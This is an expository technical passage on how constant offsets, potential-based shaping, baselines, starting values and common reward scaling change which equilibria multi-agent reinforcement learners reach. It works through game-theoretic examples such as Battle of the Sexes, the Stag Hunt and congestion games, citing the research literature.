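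Offsets can also make cooperation impossible to sustain. The previous section used them to turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a zero-sum game with the same one-shot equilibrium. When players repeat the original game, they can sustain cooperation with grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever, if γ is at least 1/2. In the zero-sum version, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pay 0, so defecting forever doesn't punish the other player. A player who defects first gains 1 and loses nothing afterwards, whatever the value of γ.

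These effects require players who react to the past. Garrido-Merchán describes a repeated game as a Markov game whose state is the history of play, and notes that policies which ignore this history can sustain only the equilibria of the one-shot game. If every player's policy ignores it, the bonus for an opponent's cooperation again leaves the equilibria unchanged. In Markov games with more than one state, even agents without memory can react to each other, because each agent's actions can change the state the others see.

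### Rewards that cancel over time

Developers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress, such as moving closer to a goal, so that agents don't have to learn from a rare final reward alone. Because the agents influence which states they visit, these added rewards can change the equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves that one kind of shaping never changes the equilibria. It extends a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved for single agents in 1999.

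The method gives each state s a number Φᵢ(s), called its potential, which can differ between agents. When the game moves from state s to state s′, agent i receives an extra

Fᵢ(s, s′) = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s).

Here γ has to be the discount factor the agent uses for its other rewards, and every terminal state must have a potential of 0. Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦᵢ(s₁) − Φᵢ(s₀)] + γ[γΦᵢ(s₂) − Φᵢ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦᵢ(s₃) − Φᵢ(s₂)] + …

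The first bracket contains γΦᵢ(s₁), and the second term subtracts it. Each later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φᵢ(s₀). No agent can influence the starting state, so shaping shifts an agent's return by the same amount under every policy, and its best responses don't change.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) uses this cancellation to prove that the equilibria stay the same no matter how many agents receive shaping. Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, that if an extra reward depends only on the old and new states but does not have this form, it changes the equilibria of some game.

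In the game their proof uses, player 1 can reach the final state directly or through an intermediate state. Suppose the extra rewards total Δ more for the detour than for the direct route, with Δ > 0. If the original game gives a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without the extra rewards and worse by Δ/2 with them. Like Tewolde's converse for one-shot games, this shows that no other form works for every game, though one could still work for a particular game.

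A constant offset is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), the extra reward at each step is c. In the Stay or Leave game, this potential is −10c while the game continues and must be 0 once it ends. An agent then gets an extra c for each step on which both stay, and an extra 10c on the last step. This is the same correction as before, since 10c is the ordinary offset of c plus the lump sum of 9c.

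*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that if the final potential is not 0, the return of an n-step episode includes an extra term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on where and when the agent finishes. In 2017, Grześ published a correction that sets the final potential to 0. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), this correction also works when episodes can end at different times and in different states.

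The same method makes the bonus in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma harmless. Let the potential be 2/γ if the opponent cooperated on the previous step and 0 otherwise. A player still gets 2 when the opponent cooperates, but loses 2/γ one step later. After discounting, the two amounts cancel, so the threshold for grim trigger returns to 1/2.

Researchers still rely on these results. For example, *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the argument to justify adding potential-based rewards for several agents.

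### The same equilibria, but a different outcome

Potential-based shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that, given the same experience, a shaped Q-learning agent makes the same choices as an unshaped one whose initial estimates for each state s are higher by Φ(s). This holds if the agent chooses actions based on the differences between its estimates in a state, as most Q-learning agents do.

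A single agent using Q-learning can find the best policy from any initial estimates, so shaping mainly affects how long learning takes. With several agents, changing what one agent tries early on also changes what the others learn.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe route, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is one equilibrium, and matching on either of the two actions gives two more. They trained pairs of Q-learning agents 100 times with each kind of extra reward.

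| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The agents match 72% of the time |
| Potential-based, highest potential for matching | The agents match 100% of the time |
| Potential-based, highest potential for a mismatch | The agents take the safe route |
| Not potential-based, with a bonus of 30 for a mismatch | The agents mismatch |

With the unhelpful potential, the agents still reached an equilibrium of the original game, but a worse one. They also settled sooner, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 without shaping, so faster convergence did not mean a better outcome. The bonus of 30 raised a payoff of −10 to 20, which made mismatching an equilibrium, although it wasn't one in the original game.

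Sometimes designers want to change the equilibria. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) consider systems such as road networks, where self-interested agents can settle on an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Potential-based shaping can't create a better one, so the researchers add other rewards and penalties, such as tolls. Their method simulates how agents respond to each set of incentives and searches for the set with the best results. They applied it to a logistics problem with 2,000 agents.

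### Is it enough to keep trajectories in the same order?

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, propose a much looser condition than potential-based shaping. They require only that an agent's old and new rewards rank all trajectories (the full sequences of states and joint actions in an episode) in the same order. They state that this keeps the agent's best responses the same, and that if it holds for every agent, the Nash equilibria also stay the same. This would allow a program to replace the rewards completely, as long as better episodes still scored higher than worse ones.

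Their proof fixes the other agents' policies, which leaves the remaining agent with a single-agent problem. It then applies an earlier theorem for environments without randomness, where each sequence of actions leads to exactly one trajectory. The agent just has to find the trajectory with the highest return, so only the ranking of trajectories by return matters.

The argument fails if the other agents randomise, which Abboud and Gal's definition of a policy allows. An agent then has to choose between gambles over trajectories, and the value of a gamble depends on how much better one trajectory is than another. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a single-agent example in which a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky action gives either a positive reward or -10, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the positive reward is 11 and worse if it is 9, even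 though the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

The heads-or-tails game from the previous section is a counterexample to the claim about equilibria. It is a Markov game that lasts one step, so each pair of actions is a trajectory. Squaring its payoffs preserves both players' rankings of the trajectories but changes the game's only equilibrium, which is mixed.

A narrower version of the claim does hold. If the environment has no randomness and always starts in the same state, keeping the order preserves every equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

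That version doesn't cover the training runs in *ARMS*, where agents sample their moves from a learned distribution. The method also preserves the order only approximately, as Abboud and Gal acknowledge. It learns rewards by comparing pairs of 16-step segments, but in most of the experiments agents receive the original reward only every 20 steps, so some segments contain no reward to compare.

The learned rewards can still help training. Abboud and Gal tested them with groups of 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to navigate a grid without colliding. When the original rewards were infrequent, agents with learned rewards generally collected more of the original reward than agents with potential-based shaping or no shaping, especially in larger groups. But with too little exploration, some agents learned to step back and forth for a small reward on every other move, and the learned rewards reinforced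 this behavior.

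## How adding a constant changes what agents learn

An offset leaves the equilibria unchanged as long as the agents can't affect how long the game lasts. In that case, it can change the outcome only through how the agents learn. The constant cancels in learning rules that use only differences between payoffs. But some rules use the reward itself at some point, and an offset can then change which equilibrium the agents reach or stop them from reaching any.

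### Learning rules that cancel the offset

Many agents choose actions by softmax, a formula that gives better actions higher probabilities without ruling any out. If action a has expected payoff u(a), the agent chooses it with probability

exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. An offset c multiplies every term, above and below the line, by exp(c/τ), so the probability doesn't change. For example, if player 2 tosses a fair coin in Battle of the Sexes, A is worth 1 to player 1 and B is worth 0.5. At τ = 0.5, player 1 chooses A with probability 0.73, and still does so if the payoffs are 51 and 50.5.

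Policy gradient also cancels the offset if the agent knows its exact expected payoffs. Suppose the agent keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities by softmax with τ = 1. The exact gradient changes the score of action a in proportion to

π(a)·[u(a) − ū],

where π(a) is the current probability of a, and ū is the agent's average payoff under its current policy. An offset raises u(a) and ū equally. Regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better than the agent's actual play, also depends only on such differences.

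### Policy gradient from single samples

Agents in training rarely have access to their expected payoffs. Instead, an agent samples an action a with probability π(a), receives a reward r, and raises the score of a by ηr(1 − π(a)), where η is the learning rate. It lowers the score of every other action b by ηrπ(b). Averaged over the actions the agent might sample, this update equals the exact gradient step. An offset doesn't change that average, but it can greatly change individual updates.

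Suppose both players in Battle of the Sexes initially choose each action with probability 0.5, have a learning rate of 0.1, and fail to match on their first actions. Both receive a reward of 0, so neither changes its policy. With an offset of 50, both receive 50 for the same mismatch. Each player then raises the score of its chosen action by 2.5 and lowers the score of the other by 2.5. This gap of 5 gives the chosen action a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993.

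The average update is the same in both cases. It raises player 1's score for A by 0.0125, which is 200 times smaller than the 2.5 that the offset adds or subtracts at each sample.

The players now nearly always repeat the mismatch, and each repetition brings another reward of 50, which reinforces the habit. Either player would gain by switching, but after 460 more steps there is still about an even chance that neither has tried its other action.

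The usual remedy is a baseline b, a reference value that the agent subtracts from the reward before the update. A baseline of 50 would cancel an offset of 50. More generally, adding c to the rewards has the same effect as lowering the baseline by c, so results about baselines also apply to offsets.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied how baselines affect a single agent choosing between actions with fixed rewards. They mainly used natural policy gradient, which divides the update by the probability of the sampled action in this setting. In their simplest problem, the better action pays 1 and the worse one pays 0. They proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. They also ran the problem 100 times at each of three learning rates with a baseline of −1, which is equivalent to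 raising the rewards to 2 and 1. The agent got stuck on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the lowest learning rate to the highest.

When the reward minus the baseline is positive for every action, each update makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just tried. Chung and colleagues call such updates committal. A high baseline makes the agent less likely to repeat that action, so it keeps exploring. In the two-action problem, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 makes every update favour the better action.

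Low baselines can do harm beyond making the updates noisier. Chung and colleagues tested this with three actions that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one with the lowest variance, which give updates of exactly equal variance. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs they plotted reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. With the lower one, some runs settled on the action that pays 0.7. They also prove that the lowest-variance baseline can lead to a worse action in this problem, while a baseline with more variance always leads to the best one.

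In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) explain how subtracting a baseline from the reward keeps an agent from getting stuck on one action. If an agent without a baseline keeps sampling the same action, the combined probability of the others shrinks exponentially. The sum of that probability over all steps is finite, so the agent may never try another action. If the agent subtracts its true average reward, its updates get smaller as the policy becomes more certain, and the other actions' combined probability falls no faster than 1/t after t steps. The sum is then infinite, so the agent eventually tries another action. Mei and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best action with probability 1.

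It can take a long time, however. In one of their simulations, the agent started with a 0.88 probability of choosing an action worth 0.95, when the best action was worth 0.97. The agent needed about 8 million steps to leave the worse action.

These are single-agent results. In a game, an agent's best action depends on what the others do, so escaping from one action doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. The proof by Mei and colleagues also assumes that the agent knows its true average reward, but in practice the agent has to estimate that average. If the estimate starts at 0 and moves 1% of the way to the latest reward at each step, then after 100 steps, subtracting it still leaves about 18 of an offset of 50. By then, the first few updates may already have fixed the agents' behaviour.

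### Q-learning from fixed starting values

Let Q(s, a) be a Q-learning agent's estimate for action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and moving to state s′, the agent changes the estimate by

α·[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where α is here the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The estimates have to start somewhere, often at 0. With an offset c, all the true returns rise by c/(1 − γ) in a game that never ends, but the starting estimates stay where they are.

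To see the effect, write each estimate as Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + c/(1 − γ). If we put this into the update with reward r + c, the constants in the bracket are

c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = 0.

Adding a constant c to every reward has the same effect on learning as leaving the rewards unchanged and lowering every starting value by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, as Devlin and Kudenko's result on potential-based shaping implies.

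Conversely, raising all the starting values by d has the same effect as an offset of −(1 − γ)d. Small offsets can therefore have a large effect when γ is close to 1. An offset of 1 is equivalent to lowering every starting value by 1 if γ = 0, by 10 if γ = 0.9 and by 100 if γ = 0.99. In a game with a fixed end, an offset of c is equivalent to lowering the starting values by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) when n steps are left, so the equivalent change is smaller near the end.

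A starting value above the true return is optimistic. Each action the agent tries then returns less than its starting value, so the agent tries the other actions too. With a pessimistic starting value, the first action looks better than the untried ones, and the agent may never try anything else.

Battle of the Sexes shows how this can change the outcome. Suppose each player starts with an estimate of 0 for both actions. With γ = 0 and a learning rate of 1, an action's estimate is the last reward it brought. Each player always chooses the action with the higher estimate and tosses a coin to break ties.

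| Offset | Where the players end up |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always at (A, A) or (B, B) |
| 1 | At a mismatch in half of all runs |
| −3 | Always at (A, A) or (B, B), after trying both actions |

Without an offset, a mismatch leaves both estimates at 0, so the players choose at random again until they match. With an offset of 1, a mismatch gives a reward of 1, which is higher than the untried action's estimate of 0, so both players repeat the mismatch forever. With an offset of −3, every reward is negative, so both players try both actions before settling. Occasional random choices would end the mismatch, because a player who switched actions while the other did not would get a higher reward and keep the new action.

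*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to single agents that store their estimates in a neural network. A new network's outputs are usually near 0, so a negative offset makes the agent optimistic and a positive one makes it pessimistic. In the paper's experiments with agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded data, a positive offset improved performance and a negative one worsened it. Untried actions are risky for these agents because they can't test them.

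When agents had to explore, the effect reversed. In five tasks, including small mazes, Sun and colleagues found that an offset of −0.5 improved exploration. A popular curiosity method, which gives agents a positive bonus for unfamiliar situations, performed worse than no bonus. They attribute this to the bonus acting as a positive offset, and the method worked once they shifted the bonus below 0. In tasks that end at a goal, a negative offset also rewards finishing early, which may explain some of the gain.

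### When an offset decides between cooperation and defection

With several agents, starting values can determine which equilibrium they reach. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two Q-learning agents that remember only the last joint action. Self-play here means that the agents share one table of estimates. In the experiments, each agent gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3.8 and the other gets 1.8. The discount factor is 0.6.

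Always defecting is an equilibrium of this repeated game. Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both agents did the same thing last time and defects otherwise, is also an equilibrium if the agents explore little and γ exceeds 0.125. This threshold is the gain from defecting alone (3.8 − 3.6) divided by the gain from mutual cooperation (3.6 − 2). An offset doesn't change the threshold because it cancels in both differences.

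Bertrand and colleagues prove that agents that start by always defecting and never explore will learn Pavlov if their starting values fall in certain ranges. The next table shows the ranges for the two most important values, the same ranges after an offset of 1, and a set of starting values that meets the original conditions.

| Starting value of cooperating | No offset | Offset of 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
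| **After both defected** | 5 to 6.5 | 7.5 to 9 | 6 |
| **After both cooperated** | 6.5 to 9 | 9 to 11.5 | 8 |

In the example, the starting value of defecting after both agents defected is 7, which is below the 8 in the table, as the theorem requires. Defecting also starts with a higher value than cooperating in every other state.

At first, both agents defect at every step. Mutual defection forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, so their estimate for it falls from 7 towards 5. Once it drops below 6, they try cooperating after a mutual defection, and then alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. This makes their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation fall towards 6.5, and when it drops below 8, they keep cooperating. Mutual cooperation forever is worth 9, so they have no reason to change again.

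With an offset of 1, mutual defection forever is worth 7.5. The agents' estimate of its value now rises from 7 towards 7.5 and never falls below 6, so they defect forever. The offset doesn't change the game's equilibria, but training now reaches the worse one.

Adding an offset c moves every bound in the table by 2.5c, because 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. For these starting values, the theorem guarantees cooperation only if the offset is between −0.2 and 0.4. At 0.4 or above, the agents always defect. Below −0.2, the theorem does not determine the outcome, but when Bertrand and colleagues ran agents from starting tables that broke one of the conditions, the agents did not reach Pavlov.

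A little random exploration doesn't remove this dependence. Bertrand and colleagues prove that with suitable starting values, a small learning rate and little exploration, the agents still reach a cooperative policy with high probability. But in their simulations, agents that chose the action with the lower estimate 20% of the time never learned to cooperate.

They also trained neural networks, where nobody sets the starting values directly. They trained each network first against an opponent that played at random, then against itself, and the networks learned Pavlov after about 6,000 updates. Training against the random opponent first could also protect against an offset, because if this phase lasts long enough, the network's estimates already include the offset when self-play begins.

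The proofs depend on the shared table. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which agents with separate tables switch between strategies but mostly play Pavlov. Starting values matter in other games too. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that when Q-learning firms set prices, the initial table alone can determine the outcome.

Enough early exploration can remove the effect, at least in easy games. In a harmony game, each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. In *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026), Q-learning agents that began by choosing entirely at random learned to always cooperate in all 1,000 runs that started from a Q-table of zeros, and in all 1,000 that started from a Q-table favouring Pavlov. Agents that started from zeros but explored only 2% of the time at first learned this strategy less often.

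Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information*, remark that many descriptions of multi-agent methods don't state the starting values, even though these can be very important. Their method, R-lopars, plays at random for 50 to 100 rounds, records the highest reward it receives, and sets every starting value to that reward divided by 1 − γ. An offset c then adds c/(1 − γ) to the starting values, the same amount it adds to the true returns, so it doesn't affect later choices.

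Optimism doesn't always help, though. Crandall and colleagues ran tournaments with two versions of Q-learning that differed only in whether their starting values were optimistic or random. In the Stag Hunt, the optimistic version had the highest average payoff of all the methods. In a game whose payoffs were half those in Battle of the Sexes, the random version came third and the optimistic one ranked lower.

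### Payoffs measured from a reference point

Psychologists and economists have tested how offsets affect people. In a 1998 experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Erev, participants guessed 500 times which of two events would happen. One event had a probability of 0.7, so the best strategy was to guess it every time. In all three groups, a correct guess earned 4 points more than a wrong one, but the payoffs for wrong and correct guesses were 0 and 4 in the first group, −2 and 2 in the second, and −4 and 0 in the third. Participants who could not lose points chose the likelier event significantly less often than those in the other two groups.

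Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, repeated the test with 56 students, who played a two-action game in pairs for 500 rounds. The players' choices determined each one's chance of winning. Winning and losing paid 1 and 0 in one condition, and 0.5 and −0.5 in the other, where a larger starting payment made up the difference. Players chose the action with the higher average payoff so far 63.2% of the time when losing paid 0 and 67.9% of the time when it paid −0.5, a small but significant difference.

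Players who respond more strongly to payoffs don't necessarily get closer to equilibrium. In the condition with losses, player 2 appeared closer to its equilibrium strategy, but player 1 moved further away at first.

The researchers explained these results with a model in which a player compares each payoff with an adjustable reference point. The player becomes more likely to repeat an action if its payoff is above the reference point and less likely if it is below. The reference point starts at 0 and slowly moves towards the payoffs the player receives, like a learned baseline. If all payoffs are positive, even bad choices are reinforced at first, so learning is slower.

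This model predicts that larger offsets have larger effects. If the payoffs in the guessing task were 100 and 104, the reference point would be only about 65 after 100 rounds, and both guesses would receive strong reinforcement. Erev and colleagues calculate that the player would still be choosing almost at random after 500 rounds, which they consider implausible for people.

They tested the prediction with 28 students and payoffs of either 2 and 6 or −6 and −2. This offset of 8 had no significant effect, although an offset of 2 had mattered in the 1998 experiment. Adding rounds that always paid 0 also had no effect. They conclude that an offset matters to people mainly near 0, where it can turn gains into losses.

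One of the models that fitted the results better than the original assumes that people sometimes choose whichever action has led to fewer losses. An artificial agent does not avoid losses this way unless someone programs it to. An agent that used the original model's learning rule would learn more slowly with a large offset, as that model predicts.

### Reward centering

An agent can also remove an offset by subtracting its average reward from each reward. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reward Centering* that agents keep a running estimate of this average and learn from the difference. Adding c to every reward raises the average by c, so the difference stays the same once the estimate has adjusted.

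Centering also keeps the estimated returns small. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a loop of three states and gets a reward of 3 once per loop. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three states are worth about 101, 99 and 100. An agent without centering has to learn the shared 100 before the small differences become clear. With centering, the values are about 1, −1 and 0.

In one experiment, a Q-learning agent learned to accept or reject jobs for a group of servers in five versions of the task, which added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Without centering, its learning varied greatly with the offset, but with centering it was similar in all five versions.

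A running average of rewards works if the agent learns about the policy it is following. A Q-learning agent follows a partly random policy while estimating the returns of a better one, and the two policies can have different average rewards. Naik and colleagues therefore adjust the average using the same prediction errors that update the Q-values. They prove that this version converges for a single agent that stores its estimates in a table and chooses actions in a fixed way.

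Centering makes learning less dependent on the offset, but it doesn't restore the outcome the agents would have reached with the original rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example above, the average reward is 2 while both agents defect, so centering acts like an offset of −2, which is outside the range where the theorem guarantees cooperation. If the agents began to cooperate, the average would rise towards 3.6 and the effective offset would change with it. With several agents, each one's average reward also depends on what the others are learning.

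Naik and colleagues designed the method for tasks that never end. They warn that in tasks that do end, the method can change which policy is best, as any offset can.

Centering also can't remove an offset that varies with the opponents' actions, even though such an offset leaves the equilibria of a one-shot game unchanged. Suppose player 1 in Battle of the Sexes gets an extra 50 whenever player 2 chooses A, which happens half the time. Subtracting the average bonus of 25 leaves +25 when player 2 chooses A and −25 otherwise. If player 1 learns by sampled policy gradient, these remaining offsets still produce large updates in random directions. A baseline that depended on player 2's action could remove the whole bonus without changing the average update, because the two players choose independently.

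## How a common scale changes what agents learn

Multiplying every agent's rewards by the same positive factor α leaves the equilibria unchanged in both one-shot and Markov games. As with an offset, the factor can therefore change the outcome only through the learning rule. In many common rules, it has exactly the same effect as raising or lowering the learning rate.

### Scale as a learning rate

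In exact policy gradient, an agent changes the score of action a by ηπ(a)·[u(a) − ū]. Multiplying the rewards by α multiplies the bracket by α, so making the rewards 10 times as large has exactly the same effect as making the learning rate η 10 times as large. In multiplicative weights, an agent multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηu(a)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Scaling the rewards is again equivalent to scaling η, because the update depends only on their product.

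If the steps are tiny, learning is nearly continuous, and a common scale changes only its speed. In the first section's version of Battle of the Sexes, players who started at p = q = 0.5 approached the mixed equilibrium, but doubling player 1's payoffs led them to (A, A) instead. If we double both players' payoffs, they move twice as fast along the original path and again approach the mixed equilibrium. Speed still matters if training stops after a fixed number of steps, because agents with very small rewards may not have moved far by then.

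With larger steps, the path can change. Suppose the players in Battle of the Sexes learn by sampled policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.1, starting from p = 0.8 and q = 0.5. If the rewards are small enough, the players nearly always end at (A, A). If all payoffs are multiplied by 100, a single match makes both players almost certain to repeat it, while a mismatch gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing. The first match therefore decides the outcome, and in a fifth of runs that match is on B.

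### Cycles and chaos in congestion games

Large steps can also stop agents from settling, even when they know their expected payoffs exactly. The clearest results come from congestion games, in which a route or other resource gives each user a lower payoff when more agents use it. Congestion games are potential games, so agents who take turns improving their own payoffs always reach an equilibrium, but they may not if they all move at once.

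Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study two agents who each choose between two routes. A route costs 1/2 for an agent who has it to itself and 1 for each agent if both use it. Suppose both agents start with the same probability x of choosing route 1. They then stay identical, and multiplicative weights changes x to

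x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(K(x − b))),

where b = 1/2 is the mixed equilibrium and K is the learning rate times the scale of the costs. Palaiopanos and colleagues use K = 10. The next table compares their game with one in which all costs are half as large.

| Step | x with costs halved (K = 5) | x with original costs (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
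| 3 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

With the original costs, both agents leave the busier route so quickly that the other one becomes even busier. Each agent's probability of choosing a given route ends up alternating between about 0.145 and 0.855. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that almost every shared starting point leads to this cycle.

In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analyse the same formula for a large population of travellers, where b can be any share between 0 and 1. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance from b by 1 − Kb(1 − b). The distance shrinks if this number is between −1 and 1, so the population can settle at b only if K is at most 2/(b(1 − b)). A common scale multiplies K but doesn't affect b, so a large enough scale makes the equilibrium unstable, however small the learning rate.

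Beyond that point, the outcome depends on b. If b = 1/2, the population converges from every starting point when K is at most 8. When K is larger, it ends in a two-step cycle from nearly every starting point. If b is anything else, a large enough K produces cycles of every length and Li-Yorke chaos, in which there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and then moving apart again. Palaiopanos and colleagues give an example with two agents in which route 2 costs 1.4 times as much as route 1, with b = 3/4 and K = 24.

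Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average of x over time approaches b for every K, even when the path is chaotic, so this average doesn't show whether x itself settles. But each day's travel cost depends on that day's x, not on the average. The paper's formula gives an average cost of about 1.5 times the equilibrium cost in the cycle at K = 10, rising towards 2 as K grows.

Lowering the learning rate during training helps. If the rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, K does too and eventually drops below the threshold. But multiplying the costs by 10 makes K take 100 times as long to get there.

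The two-agent cycle depends on both agents starting with the same strategy. If one starts with a 0.60 probability of choosing route 1 and the other with 0.61, multiplicative weights with K = 10 widens the gap at every step. After five steps, the probabilities are 0.005 and 0.993, which is close to one of the game's pure equilibria.

A small change to the learning rule also removes the cycles. In the linear version of multiplicative weights, an agent multiplies each probability by 1 − εC instead of (1 − ε)^C, where C is the action's expected cost and ε is the learning rate. With the learning rate Palaiopanos and colleagues use, one step of the linear version moves x from 0.6 to almost exactly 0.5. They prove that every step lowers the expected potential unless the agents are already at a resting point. The linear version therefore converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game, if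 the resting points are isolated and every action starts with a positive probability.

This protects against a common scale only while 1 − εC stays positive, as the rule requires. If the largest cost is 1 and ε = 0.1, the costs can be multiplied by any factor below 10.

### A different equilibrium from the same start

A large common scale can also lead agents to a different equilibrium. In one Stag Hunt, for example, each player gets 3 if both hunt stag and 1.5 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Hunting stag is better if the partner does so with probability above 0.6. The next table shows each player's probability of hunting stag under multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1.

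| Step | Scale 1 | Scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.85, 0.59 | 0.06, 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.72 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.83 | 0.00, 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.00, 0.00 |

At scale 1, player 1's preference for stag weakens slightly while player 2 comes to prefer it too, and both then settle on stag. At scale 10, player 1 immediately switches from stag to hare, just as player 2 switches to stag. They keep choosing different actions until both happen to choose hare. They then stay with hare, which gives them half the payoff they would get if both chose stag.

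Under the same rule, the scale doesn't change which equilibrium the players reach in Battle of the Sexes. If the players choose A with probabilities p and q, their log-odds of choosing A are ln(p/(1 − p)) and ln(q/(1 − q)). Each step changes the sum of these log-odds by 3α(p + q − 1). The sum is positive exactly when p + q is above 1, so once it is positive it keeps growing, and the players end at (A, A).

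### Fixed temperatures and quantal response equilibria

In the cases so far, the scale changes how agents learn but not the points where they can settle. It changes those points too if the agents explore by a fixed amount, as they do under softmax with a fixed temperature τ. Unlike an offset, a scale does not cancel in softmax. Multiplying the payoffs by α has the same effect as dividing τ by α, so a larger α makes choices less random.

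The same thing happens if a program adds an entropy bonus to the reward to encourage exploration. The entropy of a strategy is −Σπ(a) ln π(a), which is highest when the agent chooses all actions with equal probability. The strategy that maximises expected payoff plus τ times entropy is softmax with temperature τ. So if a developer scales the rewards but not the bonus, the bonus counts for more or less relative to the rewards.

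When all agents respond to one another in this way, they settle at a quantal response equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the softmax response to the others' strategies. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to describe people, who make mistakes but make serious ones less often. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, point out that multiplying a game's payoffs by a positive constant changes its quantal response equilibria. They consider this a problem in principle, because the two sets of payoffs describe the same preferences. The change may still be realistic, since people may play differently when the stakes are higher.

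A matching game shows how large the effect can be. Two players choose A or B and each get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. At any scale, the Nash equilibria are both choosing A, both choosing B, and both tossing fair coins. Now suppose both players use softmax with a temperature of 1. If player 2 chooses A with probability q, player 1 chooses it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(2q − 1))),

and the same formula with p and q exchanged holds for player 2. The two equations have a solution only where p = q. If p were larger than q, player 1 would be responding to a lower probability than player 2 and so would have to choose A less often, which is a contradiction.

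Random play, with p = q = 1/2, is a solution at every scale. Near it, a small increase in q raises p by α/2 times that amount. If α is at most 2, the players' responses never amplify a shift away from random play, and it is the only solution. If α is above 2, their responses amplify small shifts until the players settle near one of the pure equilibria.

| Scale | Probability of A at each quantal response equilibrium | Chance of a match at the best one |
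|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.50, 0.93 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 | 96% |

The agents never learn to coordinate at scale 1, however long they train, but they almost always match at scale 4. Multiplying the temperature by the same factor as the rewards would cancel the effect.

With the original payoffs, Battle of the Sexes at a temperature of 1 also has only one resting point. There, player 1 chooses A with probability 0.57 and player 2 with probability 0.43, so they match less than half the time. Doubling all payoffs creates two more resting points. At the new point near (A, A), player 1 chooses A with probability 0.96 and player 2 with probability 0.85.

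### Jumps between equilibria

Agents that explore at a fixed temperature do come to rest in many games if their steps are small. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study smooth Q-learning, a continuous-time version of Q-learning with softmax choices. The probability π(a) grows at the relative rate

[u(a) − ū] − τ·[ln π(a) − average of ln π],

where both averages use the agent's current strategy. The first bracket favours actions that pay more than average, and the second pushes the agent back towards random play. With rewards scaled by α, the whole expression becomes α times the same expression with temperature τ/α. The agents therefore move α times as fast and also behave as if the temperature were lower.

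Leonardos and Piliouras prove that these agents converge to quantal response equilibria in every weighted potential game, even if their temperatures differ. But changing the temperature can create or remove equilibria, and this can move the agents permanently from one equilibrium to another.

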